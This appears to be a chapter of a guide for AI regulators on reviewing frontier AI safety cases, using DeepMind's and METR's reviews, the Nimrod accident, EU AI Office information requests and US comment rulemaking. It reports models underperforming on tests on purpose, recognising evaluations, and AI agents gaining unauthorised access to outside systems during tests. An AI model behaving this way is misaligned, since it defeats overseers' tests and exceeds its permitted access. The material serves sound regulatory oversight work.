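The reviewer should check that a piece of evidence exists before asking how strong it is. DeepMind's diagram gave "threat modelling and examples" as the support for its claim about workplace oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. DeepMind had also cited two works to show that a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm, but one of them described failures that don't require it.

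To weigh evidence that does exist, Assurance 2.0 uses a measure from confirmation theory, the part of philosophy that studies how evidence supports a claim. The measure is how much more likely a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take Alder's score of 31, and suppose for now that Alder tested the right version. With web search off, a safe product might have a 95 per cent chance of scoring below the limit of 50. A dangerous product might still have an 80 per cent chance, because much of its danger comes from what it finds online. The passing score is then only about 1.2 times as likely from a safe product (0.95 ÷ 0.80). A reviewer who started at even odds should now be only about 54 per cent confident that the product is safe.

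Now suppose Alder had left search on, and that a dangerous product would then have only a 10 per cent chance of passing. A safe product would be 9.5 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so a pass would raise the reviewer's confidence that the product is safe to about 90 per cent. The company would report the same result, a score below the limit, with search on or off.

These probabilities are invented, and real reviewers seldom have good ones. The DeepMind team decided against publishing numbers because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The team instead used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed. The safety case depended on the wider claim that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness that would matter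 in real use, which the tests supported only weakly.

The reviewers gave the lower grade for several reasons. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. A model could also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as clumsiness with tools, or because it was underperforming on purpose, a possibility DeepMind had acknowledged but not ruled out.

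The two people who did the weighing found that it made them think carefully, but its outputs were not directly useful. They suggest doing it if time permits. An agency short of time could ask the question only about the two or three results that the whole case depends on.

### The counter-case and the remaining doubt

A list of defeaters can leave a decision-maker unsure which ones matter, so the reviewers combined theirs into three "counter-cases". Each is a structured argument that DeepMind had not established its conclusion, and it doesn't have to show that the system will cause harm.

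One argued that the tests could not support the conclusions DeepMind had drawn from them. Another criticized the comparison between overseeing AI and overseeing employees, since AI systems work faster and can produce more than people have time to check. The third argued that no amount of product testing is enough without evidence about the company, such as how it controls changes to the model and who has the authority to stop a release.

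This last argument would defeat any safety case that rests on test results alone, and the reviewers themselves say that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. An agency that treated the argument as decisive might have to reject most of the cases it received. It could instead ask for the missing evidence about the company and, in the meantime, record the gap as an unresolved doubt.

The review should end with a statement of those doubts that a senior official with no training in biology could act on. DeepMind listed important weaknesses in its own safety case but concluded that the case would hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. Given the version mismatch in Alder's logs, the statement on its case might read: "The evidence suggests that an earlier version of this model, without web search, gives a novice little help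 with virology. It does not support that claim for the product on sale. Alder should test the current version with search on, and justify its limit of 50."

### Sending a case back early

Each member of the DeepMind team read the safety case alone before the structured work began, to avoid groupthink. Between them they noticed many of the problems they later spent weeks documenting, and they could already see that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more problems.

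The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked DeepMind for the missing material before going further. SCSC likewise advises stopping at a failed stage. Instead, the team spent part of its time producing material that DeepMind had not supplied, including the diagram of the system and an analysis of how harm could occur.

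An agency's review could therefore take more or less than four person-months, so staffing estimates based on that figure are uncertain. Answers from the company would save some of this work, but the agency would need time to read them, and the figure covers only one round of review. It is probably most efficient for two or three experienced people to read the case separately in the first week, send the company their questions about the decision, the claim and the system, and wait for the answers before reviewing the evidence.

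The exercise is weaker as evidence that Assurance 2.0 works, because Bloomfield helped create the method and no second team reviewed the same safety case without it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had much closer contact with Anthropic, whose argument it reviewed in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers only that argument.

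Anthropic reasoned that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer show what it could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45 per cent, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

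METR found other problems with the survey. Five people had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with only those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but said that questioning only the worried employees could bias the results. One of the five never directly gave the lower answer, so Anthropic had, in METR's summary, miscounted a missing response as a negative one. The survey form also introduced its main question by referring to abilities "we don't expect to see".

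METR also questioned the logic of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but METR argued that a model could speed up research dramatically and dangerously while people still chose its direction. In Kelly's method, this gap is a failure of coverage. Anthropic had also largely assumed that AI research could serve as an early warning for fields such as biology, and METR wanted an argument for that.

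METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, but it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based that agreement on what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field. METR graded five of Anthropic's claims on the quality of the analysis and, separately, on whether it agreed with them. It found significant problems in the analysis of three claims, but it disagreed with none of the five and was uncertain about one. Regulators would benefit from making these two judgments separately, because a single verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" would have either hidden the bad survey or suggested a danger that METR didn't believe in.

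But much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model. An official reading the report then would have had only the survey and other material from Anthropic, and METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone. METR (2026) had used similar reasoning in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of sabotage by the same model. There too it agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak. Some of its confidence came from weeks of public use without a major incident.

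The review of the research section began on 6 March, when Anthropic shared a private document about its evidence. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and its finished review on 27 April. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. METR delivered the finished review in two versions, one reviewing the report as it stood and one taking account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The second version dropped two criticisms, about the miscounted answer and the word "modest" missing from the description of the survey question. It kept the larger objections, because rewording the report could not fix a survey that had the wrong answer options.

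### Confirmation bias and paper safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage this kind of weakness. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence in its favour and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this bias among the main criticisms of the approach, along with poor guidance on building a good argument and difficulty expressing uncertainty.

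The bias can spread to the regulator. In a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that officials adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on the engineers' mailing list, asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias. It's a fair question, but he offered no data. Aviation also has detailed technical rules and long experience of accidents to guard against the bias, and AI has much less of either.

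The best-known failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, states that BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

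Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

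Haddon-Cave still thought that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, took a similar view. He wrote after a later rail accident that safety cases were meant to help people think about risk and were not an end in themselves, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, so involving an outsider does not guarantee a serious challenge.

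METR's appeal to months of safe public use only partly resembles the "safe anyway" argument. If a model could automate a field of research, some of its many users would probably notice within months, so the lack of such reports is evidence that it can't. The risk of a rare fire, however, can go unnoticed for decades. A clean record is therefore much better evidence about what a model can commonly do than about rare failures, and reviewers should ask which of the two a company is using it to support.

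The overall harm done by safety cases is harder to establish. Leveson's paper stated that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, written during the debate over the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, called this a bold statement. Drilling at sea is dangerous under any rules, so a comparison between industries can't isolate the effect of the safety case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as that companies only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective, though there is little empirical evidence either way.

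Leveson offers the most practical answer to her own criticism, which is that a reviewer should set out to show that the system is unsafe. The DeepMind reviewers took this approach. They recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm before they read the company's analysis, and note which parts of the case look weakest before they see the company's own assessment. They also recommend that safety cases carry the company's name instead of the names of individual employees, because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive harsh criticism. An adversarial reviewer can also be biased, and the Knight Capital example suggests how easily a counterexample can be accepted without enough checking. The company should therefore have a chance to answer before the agency relies on the review.

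### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A good safety case used to show that somebody understood the system, because nobody could write one otherwise. In August 2026, two of the DeepMind reviewers and four new co-authors argued that this is becoming less true, because companies now work under great time pressure and AI can produce a coherent document without anyone understanding its contents (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*). This is the Nimrod problem in a new form, since a company could now produce the document in an afternoon.

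They propose two additions to the safety case. One, the "Understanding Basis", sets out why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It covers whether the argument is coherent, whether it is based on facts, whether its simplifications are "true enough" for the purpose, and whether it is consistent with what outsiders know. They think the last two add the most to existing practice. Every safety case contains simplifications, and a reviewer who asks for a list of them will find some that matter. For example, Alder had treated its model without web search as a good enough stand-in for its product.

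The other addition is a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which the decision-maker claims to understand the decision well enough and offers evidence. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself and the reasons for framing it that way. The decision-maker should be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and whether it matters.

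The method has been tried on two examples: a fictional robotics company deciding whether to use an AI coding agent, and the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The trials produced the documents and tests of understanding, but nobody has taken the tests yet. It is too early for a regulator to require such statements, and executives could learn to recite them.

Asking for predictions is useful even without the paperwork. An official could ask the executive who approved Alder's release what the virology score would be with web search switched on, and what score would have stopped the release. An executive who understood the safety case could answer both questions, or would at least know that Alder had never run the test.

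## Getting the information that a submission leaves out

A careful review of a safety case usually raises questions that can't be answered from the document. For example, Alder may have run its virology test with web search on and left out the result. To find out, an official has to look beyond the report. The right way to do that depends on what is missing, and can range from sending an email to keeping a permanent team in the company's offices.

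### Four gaps

Information asymmetry combines four problems, and each needs its own remedy.

The agency may not know that a system exists. Alder's report covers the model it sells, but the company could be running a stronger one in-house to write code and plan experiments. The agency would not learn this from reviewing the report. The remedy is a rule that companies must declare such systems, with protection for employees who report undeclared ones.

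Even if the agency knows about a system, it may lack the evidence, such as the logs of the virology test. The remedy is to ask for it, and to have a legal power to compel an answer if asking fails.

The agency may also have evidence without knowing how the company selected it. Suppose Alder's model is dangerous and scores below the limit of 50 in only one run out of five on average. If Alder runs the test eight times and reports the lowest score, it has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of passing. That score would be genuine and would match the logs of that run. The agency needs a list of every run, including abandoned ones, and ideally a test plan that the company filed before it started. The EU Code requires random samples from each evaluation, which makes it harder to pick flattering answers within a test, but the agency can't tell from those samples how many times the company ran the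 test.

Finally, an agency may have all the information it needs but be unable to interpret it. For example, an office without a virologist can do little with a thousand pages of virology transcripts. The agency then needs people with the right expertise, and sending it more documents could make the problem worse.

Disclosure can therefore close the first three gaps at best. Rost (2026) explains why in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six ways of governing AI. At one end is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if a law required publication. At the other end are the most capable AI models, which can often detect tests and change their behaviour in response. Even with full access to such a model's weights and training logs, an evaluator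 may still be unable to predict what it will do in ordinary use.

Rost also uses a distinction by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between interactional expertise, the ability to talk credibly with specialists, and contributory expertise, the ability to do their work. AI regulators rely mostly on interactional expertise. An official who has it could follow Alder's account of the virology test and ask sensible questions, but it might take a practising virologist to notice that the test left out the hardest laboratory steps.

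Rost rated all six cases alone and offers the patterns as hypotheses. The cases with the most capable AI also tend to have the weakest institutions, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Many failures of interpretation also have more ordinary causes than a model outwitting its examiners. For example, ordinary human review was enough for METR to spot the badly chosen answer options in Anthropic's staff survey. Most agencies will probably run short of specialists well before they face problems that no specialist could help with.

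### Systems that nobody has declared

Models that a company uses only in-house are the hardest for an agency to discover, because they don't produce the user complaints, tests by researchers and press coverage that follow a public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the circular problem that results. A regulator normally establishes that its rules apply to an activity before demanding information about it. But only the company has the facts that would show whether the rules apply to an internal model, such as its computing power, abilities and uses, so the agency needs those facts to establish its authority to demand them.

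The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill introduced in September 2025, would oblige developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but officials can't send a request to a company they don't know is covered. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore break the law for years with an internal model, and officials would find out only if an employee told them or the company released the model.

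This circularity is less of a problem in practice, because the companies that train frontier models are few and well known. New York's disclosure statements, which large developers must renew every two years, will also identify them. It is harder to find out which systems each company runs. The internal-use summaries that California and New York require need not include the underlying test data. Both laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word, so each company decides whether its own use qualifies.

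In the EU, a model that never reaches the market needs no model report, so the AI Office would mainly see the company's general safety framework. Kwon and Casper suggest that a model used only inside the company might still need a report, because a recital in the AI Act treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. No court has tested whether this applies to internal use.

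Legislators could base a company's duties on what its model does, for example whether the company relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would target the risk well, but the agency would depend on the company's description of the model's use. They could instead set a limit on the total computing power a company spends on running a model, which is easier to verify but less closely related to danger. An easy first step would be an annual inventory listing every model above a certain size, released or not, so that officials could ask about a particular model by name.

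### Written questions and formal demands

An agency can send an informal written question with almost no effort, and this works best when the agency asks for something countable. Alder could answer "Was your testing thorough?" with several pages of reassurance. It would have much less room to do that if the agency asked, "How many times did you run this test, on which versions, and what was each score?" But an informal question has no legal force, so a company can delay or answer only the easy parts.

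The EU AI Office has had stronger tools since 2 August 2026 because it can now enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Three articles of the Act set out a sequence for using these powers.

| Article | What the AI Office can do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | To check whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through an interface or to source code | When the information is insufficient, or the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk |
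| 93 | Require compliance or safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When it finds non-compliance or a serious systemic risk |

An Article 91 request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Before using Article 92 or 93, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its tests and safeguards. If the company offers during Article 93 talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their conduct.

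The sources disagree about the penalty for refusing to answer. Christoph gives a maximum of 1 per cent of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, well below the 3 per cent or €15 million for breaking the Act's main rules. If so, a company with a serious breach to hide might do better to refuse. Mondaq says the lower figure applies to misleading national authorities about AI systems, and gives 3 per cent or €15 million for ignoring or misleading the AI Office about a general-purpose model. This matches Article 101 of the Act, which sets the same maximum for these offences as for breaking the rules on such models. A company that doesn't reply is not fined automatically. The Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

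### The EU's first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests in the last week of August 2026. In some, it asked developers of the most advanced models about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also sent requests about copyright to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

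Reports differ on how many companies received each kind of request. Euractiv and Mondaq counted more than 30 copyright requests alone, but a Commission spokesman gave that number for all the requests together, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to roughly the spokesman's total, so probably about 10 companies had to answer the safety questions.

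The Commission did not at first name the companies it had asked for information. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). She had told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Relying on dialogue saves work, but informal answers are a weaker basis for enforcement. A short formal request to every provider would also have let the Office compare their answers.

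The requests came soon after a summer of incidents in AI testing. OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face in July, and later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests (Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes both). The AI Office asked for more information because it judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

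By early November the companies had replied to the first requests and the AI Office was analysing the answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. In an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had filed the incident reports the law requires, but the Commission was asking for more because it still didn't know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press.

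Each incident report describes one event, so even many reports don't show how many events went unreported. Virkkunen also said that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. An agency can't get information by demanding documents if the company never recorded it. The agency first has to make the company keep better logs, and then it can ask for them.

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the new questions also covered changes to the companies' safety practices and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December the Commission said it was still assessing both companies' replies. Unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against the companies, possibly that month.

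More than three months after the first requests, nobody outside the Commission and the companies could tell whether the answers had filled the gaps. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these events, because the models escaped from internal tests and the Act exempts some research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The circular problem that Kwon and Casper described has therefore appeared in one of the AI Office's first cases, although the companies had already disclosed the incidents.

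### Interviews with staff

An interview takes more of an agency's time than a letter, because someone has to prepare for it and understand the answers, but it lets the agency ask follow-up questions. Lawyers can spend weeks polishing a written reply, whereas the engineer who ran Alder's virology test could explain in a minute why the team switched web search off. Interviewing two people separately can also show whether those who did the work agree with the company's account.

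The AI Office's clearest power to interview people applies only to certain AI systems, meaning products built around a model. Mondaq describes this as a power to question anyone relevant and inspect premises. The Office directly supervises a system when the same company, or group of companies, developed both the product and the underlying model, so it could use this power in an investigation of a developer's own chatbot. For a model on its own, it can use the structured dialogue, a conversation with the company that need not include the engineers an official most wants to meet.

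### Access to the model

Access to a model lets an agency check a company's claims without relying on the company's account of its tests. The EU could not require this access before August 2026. By May, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had made available only to selected partners. These meetings had not led to access. OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was the only public body in Europe to have tested Mythos directly.

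The British institute has no legal power, so that does not explain the difference. Its experience of testing models may have helped. Rost notes that no rule obliges the institute to tell Parliament when a developer refuses it access. It is unclear whether the Commission had made a formal request for Mythos, because its spokesman avoided the question. Article 92 now lets the AI Office demand access to a model covered by the Act, and a company that refuses risks a fine.

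An agency also has to specify which version of a model it wants to test. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which are trained to comply with any request, while the public version refuses dangerous ones. Testing the public version shows how well the safeguards work, while testing the helpful-only version gives a better idea of what the model could do if someone got round them. If the agency asks only for access to "the model", Alder could truthfully provide the version that doesn't answer the agency's question.

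### The regulator's own tests

An agency that runs its own tests doesn't have to rely on the company's choice of what to measure and report, but it needs specialists, computers and a secure place to work. It could reduce the cost by repeating only the test that the safety case most depends on. For Alder, that means the virology test on the current version with web search on.

Tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because a better prompt or tool might reveal it. Rost contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium. Test results are also less reliable if models behave differently under test, and Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy. A good result from a regulator's test therefore deserves some of the same doubt as one from the company.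 Records of how the model behaves in real use would be a useful check, and the Commission's August questions about monitoring after release are a step towards getting them.

### Continuing supervision

All these tools show a system at one moment, but in-house systems in particular can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities could be very different, although no single change was large enough to trigger a new assessment under the company's own criteria.

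US bank regulators have long relied instead on permanent teams of examiners at the largest banks, who read internal reports, question managers and keep most of what they learn confidential. An examiner who reads a bank's risk reports every month can notice when one changes or stops arriving. Nuclear regulators also station inspectors at power plants. At an AI company, a resident team could see which models staff use, follow tests as they happen and learn about runs that nobody plans to report.

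Keeping regulators' staff present at companies is the most expensive of these tools. The AI Office has just over 40 people in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, so dividing them among ten companies would put about four people on each and leave nobody for other work. Being present also doesn't guarantee that supervisors will act on what they find. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

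The FDA reduces the work of reviewing changes by letting the maker of an AI medical device agree with it in advance on a list of modifications that won't need a new review. Any other modification needs one. A similar list for an AI developer might allow routine bug fixes but require a new assessment before the model gets internet access or permission to start training runs. The company would then no longer decide on its own what counts as a major change. The agency would still need logs or occasional inspections to check that the company follows the list.

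### Whistleblower channels

A whistleblower channel places little burden on the agency, since most of it falls on the person who uses the channel. It is also one of the few tools that can reveal an undeclared system. Kwon and Casper argue that insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations involving internal models.

California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation. The employee protection seems too narrow, because an engineer who discovers an undeclared model while fixing a server may have no responsibility for risk. New York's law, as Kwon and Casper read it in January 2026, had no equivalent protection.

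Even when whistleblowers are well protected, a reporting channel brings in only what somebody recognises as wrong and is willing to report. The agency also still has to verify a tip. Tips are useful mainly because they let the agency send a precise demand, naming the model, the test and the date, which a company will find hard to answer vaguely.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Their training and testing methods are trade secrets, and a description of a model's weak safeguards could help an attacker. Information given to an agency can also get out through a hacker, a careless official or a public-records law. When a journalist asked how the Commission would protect Mythos if it got access, its spokesman promised suitable precautions but gave no details.

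These arguments are stronger against publishing information than against disclosing it confidentially to a regulator. Bank, nuclear and drug regulators all handle commercial secrets, and California and New York already exempt the most sensitive AI filings from public-records law. If material is too dangerous to copy, officials could read it on the company's premises or test the model on the company's computers. Model weights warrant such precautions, unlike routine details such as the number of times Alder ran a virology test.

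Security is also a reason for companies to give the regulator more information. Kwon and Casper point out that competition pushes companies to deploy quickly and spend less on protecting their internal models, which may be the ones most worth stealing. An agency can't tell whether a company protects its models well if the company keeps its security arrangements secret even from the agency.

Reviewers should scrutinize redactions as closely as the text around them. METR examined five redactions in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and changed some of its grades because of Anthropic's private answers to its questions. A reader with only the public report could not have repeated that assessment. A reviewer who sees confidential material should state publicly which conclusions depend on it, whether the company had a good reason for each redaction, and whether the hidden text strengthens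 or weakens the safety argument.

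## Handling public and industry comments in large numbers

An agency that asks the public for comments can receive far too much information, whereas it usually has too little when it reviews one company's safety case. Thousands of people may reply, most of them repeating one another, while a few supply facts that the agency lacks. Officials have to find those few comments, and in some proceedings a court can overturn their decision if they miss one.

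### The duty to answer comments

A US federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally publish a proposal and let anyone comment on it. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires the agency to consider the comments and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts created the further duty to reply to comments, which, as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out, the Act does not explicitly require. They can set aside a rule if the agency fails to answer a significant comment, roughly one that would undermine a basic premise of the rule if it were correct.

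The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows the risk of reading comments too quickly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a plan to cut ozone pollution from 23 states, with pollution controls chosen on the assumption that all 23 would take part. Commenters warned that different controls might make sense if some states dropped out. The EPA replied only that the plan would continue in whichever states remained. Other lawsuits then removed twelve states, which accounted for over 70 per cent of the emissions that the plan addressed. By five votes to four, the Court stopped the EPA from enforcing the plan against the challengers while their case continued, because the agency had given no reasoned answer to the comments. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* describes the objection as a "single oblique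 reference" within a comment. If that is fair, a court can block a major rule because the agency did not properly answer a remark that its staff could easily have missed.

Regulators have weaker duties to respond to comments in less formal consultations. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement about AI, and *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, was one reply. The APA exempts policy statements from its comment process. A general call for views proposes no rule, so the agency has no duty to answer the replies. In the EU, the AI Act lets the AI Office invite companies, campaign groups and academics to help draw up a code of practice, but doesn't oblige it to answer each point they make. An agency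 that ignores a good comment in these settings may produce a worse policy, but it probably won't lose in court for that reason.

### From the inbox to the decision

Suppose an agency proposes a rule requiring AI companies to test each model with the tools its customers will have. Alder, which switched off web search for its virology test, would have broken this rule. The agency receives 10,000 comments: 9,000 copies of a form letter, 900 personal messages and 100 technical comments, including a 300-page submission from Alder.

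Staff first remove the duplicates. Software can group matching texts, so if 9,000 people send the same form letter, someone reads it once and records how many sent it. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), guidance from the Administrative Conference of the United States, recommends tools that can also pick out the unique content of each comment. One of the 9,000 senders might be a virologist who added a paragraph about how her laboratory uses web search, and that paragraph could be more useful than the letter.

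Next, staff separate comments that mainly express support or opposition from those with facts or arguments that need testing. They should sort by content, because a personal message can contain a serious technical point and a long law firm report may contain none.

Regulators then split the technical comments by issue. Alder's 300 pages might raise fourteen issues, and two universities might raise one of the same issues in a page each. Each issue goes to a specialist, who compares the comments on it and records the answer and any change to the rule. Comparing the comments this way means Alder gains less from the length of its submission.

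| Issue | Raised by | Judged by | Answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results change daily, so nobody can repeat a test exactly | Alder, two universities | Testing engineer | Correct | Companies must save the results that the model saw |
| Small companies can't afford the extra tests | Form letter, 40 companies | Economist | Partly correct | Small companies get six more months |
| The agency has no power over search engines | Alder | Lawyer | Mistaken: the rule covers only the company's own tests | None |

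The entry marked "None" needs especially careful reasons, because a company whose objection failed may sue. An agency can reduce all this work by asking specific questions in its proposal, as ACUS advises. For example, it could ask how much it would cost a company to repeat a test with web search turned on.

### Wagner's theory of information capture

An agency's duty to consider every submission may help whoever can send the most. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, explains how, starting with the absence of any limit on what people can submit. Appeal courts restrict the length of a legal brief and even its font size, but an agency must consider whatever arrives.

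Companies also have a legal reason to write detailed comments. A company can usually challenge a rule in court only on grounds that somebody raised with the agency during the comment period, and judges tend to disregard vague objections. A careful lawyer will therefore include every possible objection and attach supporting documents. The company doesn't pay for the time officials spend reading all this, and officials have to keep reading even when other readers would give up.

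Agencies make matters worse by answering comments at great length and writing rules that are longer and more technical than necessary, because officials fear losing in court. Even for minor rules, the EPA typically prepares more than 100 pages of responses. The process becomes expensive to follow, and groups that rely on donations drop out, partly because donors are hard to interest in technical details. The agency then hears mainly from one well-informed side, which can also threaten to sue. As the deadline approaches, officials concede points to get the rule finished.

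Wagner calls this "information capture". It doesn't require bribes or job offers, and it can happen even if the company has no plan to overwhelm anyone. One of her examples is an EPA rule on air pollution from chemical plants. Twenty-two companies and trade associations took part on the storage tank section, compared with two public-interest groups and four states or state associations. The full rule involved more than 100 disputed issues and took up 223 pages, none of which explained why the requirements for tanks were so lenient.

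The account of the law is persuasive, but only evidence can show whether poorer groups drop out and whether rules become weaker as a result.

### The study of air-toxics rules

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 EPA rules that limit toxic air pollution from different industries, nearly all the rules of this kind that the agency issued for major sources between 1994 and 2009. Law students used the agency's index of documents to count contacts with the EPA by who made them and when. They also recorded whether the EPA weakened or strengthened each rule in response to comments it considered significant.

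| Average per rule | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of formal comments | 81% | 4% |

Industry commented on every rule, and public-interest groups commented on 48 per cent of them. The imbalance was greatest before the EPA published a proposal, when most outsiders may not have known it was working on one. In the average final rule, the EPA discussed 22 significant issues and made changes on 13. Of the changes, 83 per cent weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of those to strengthen one.

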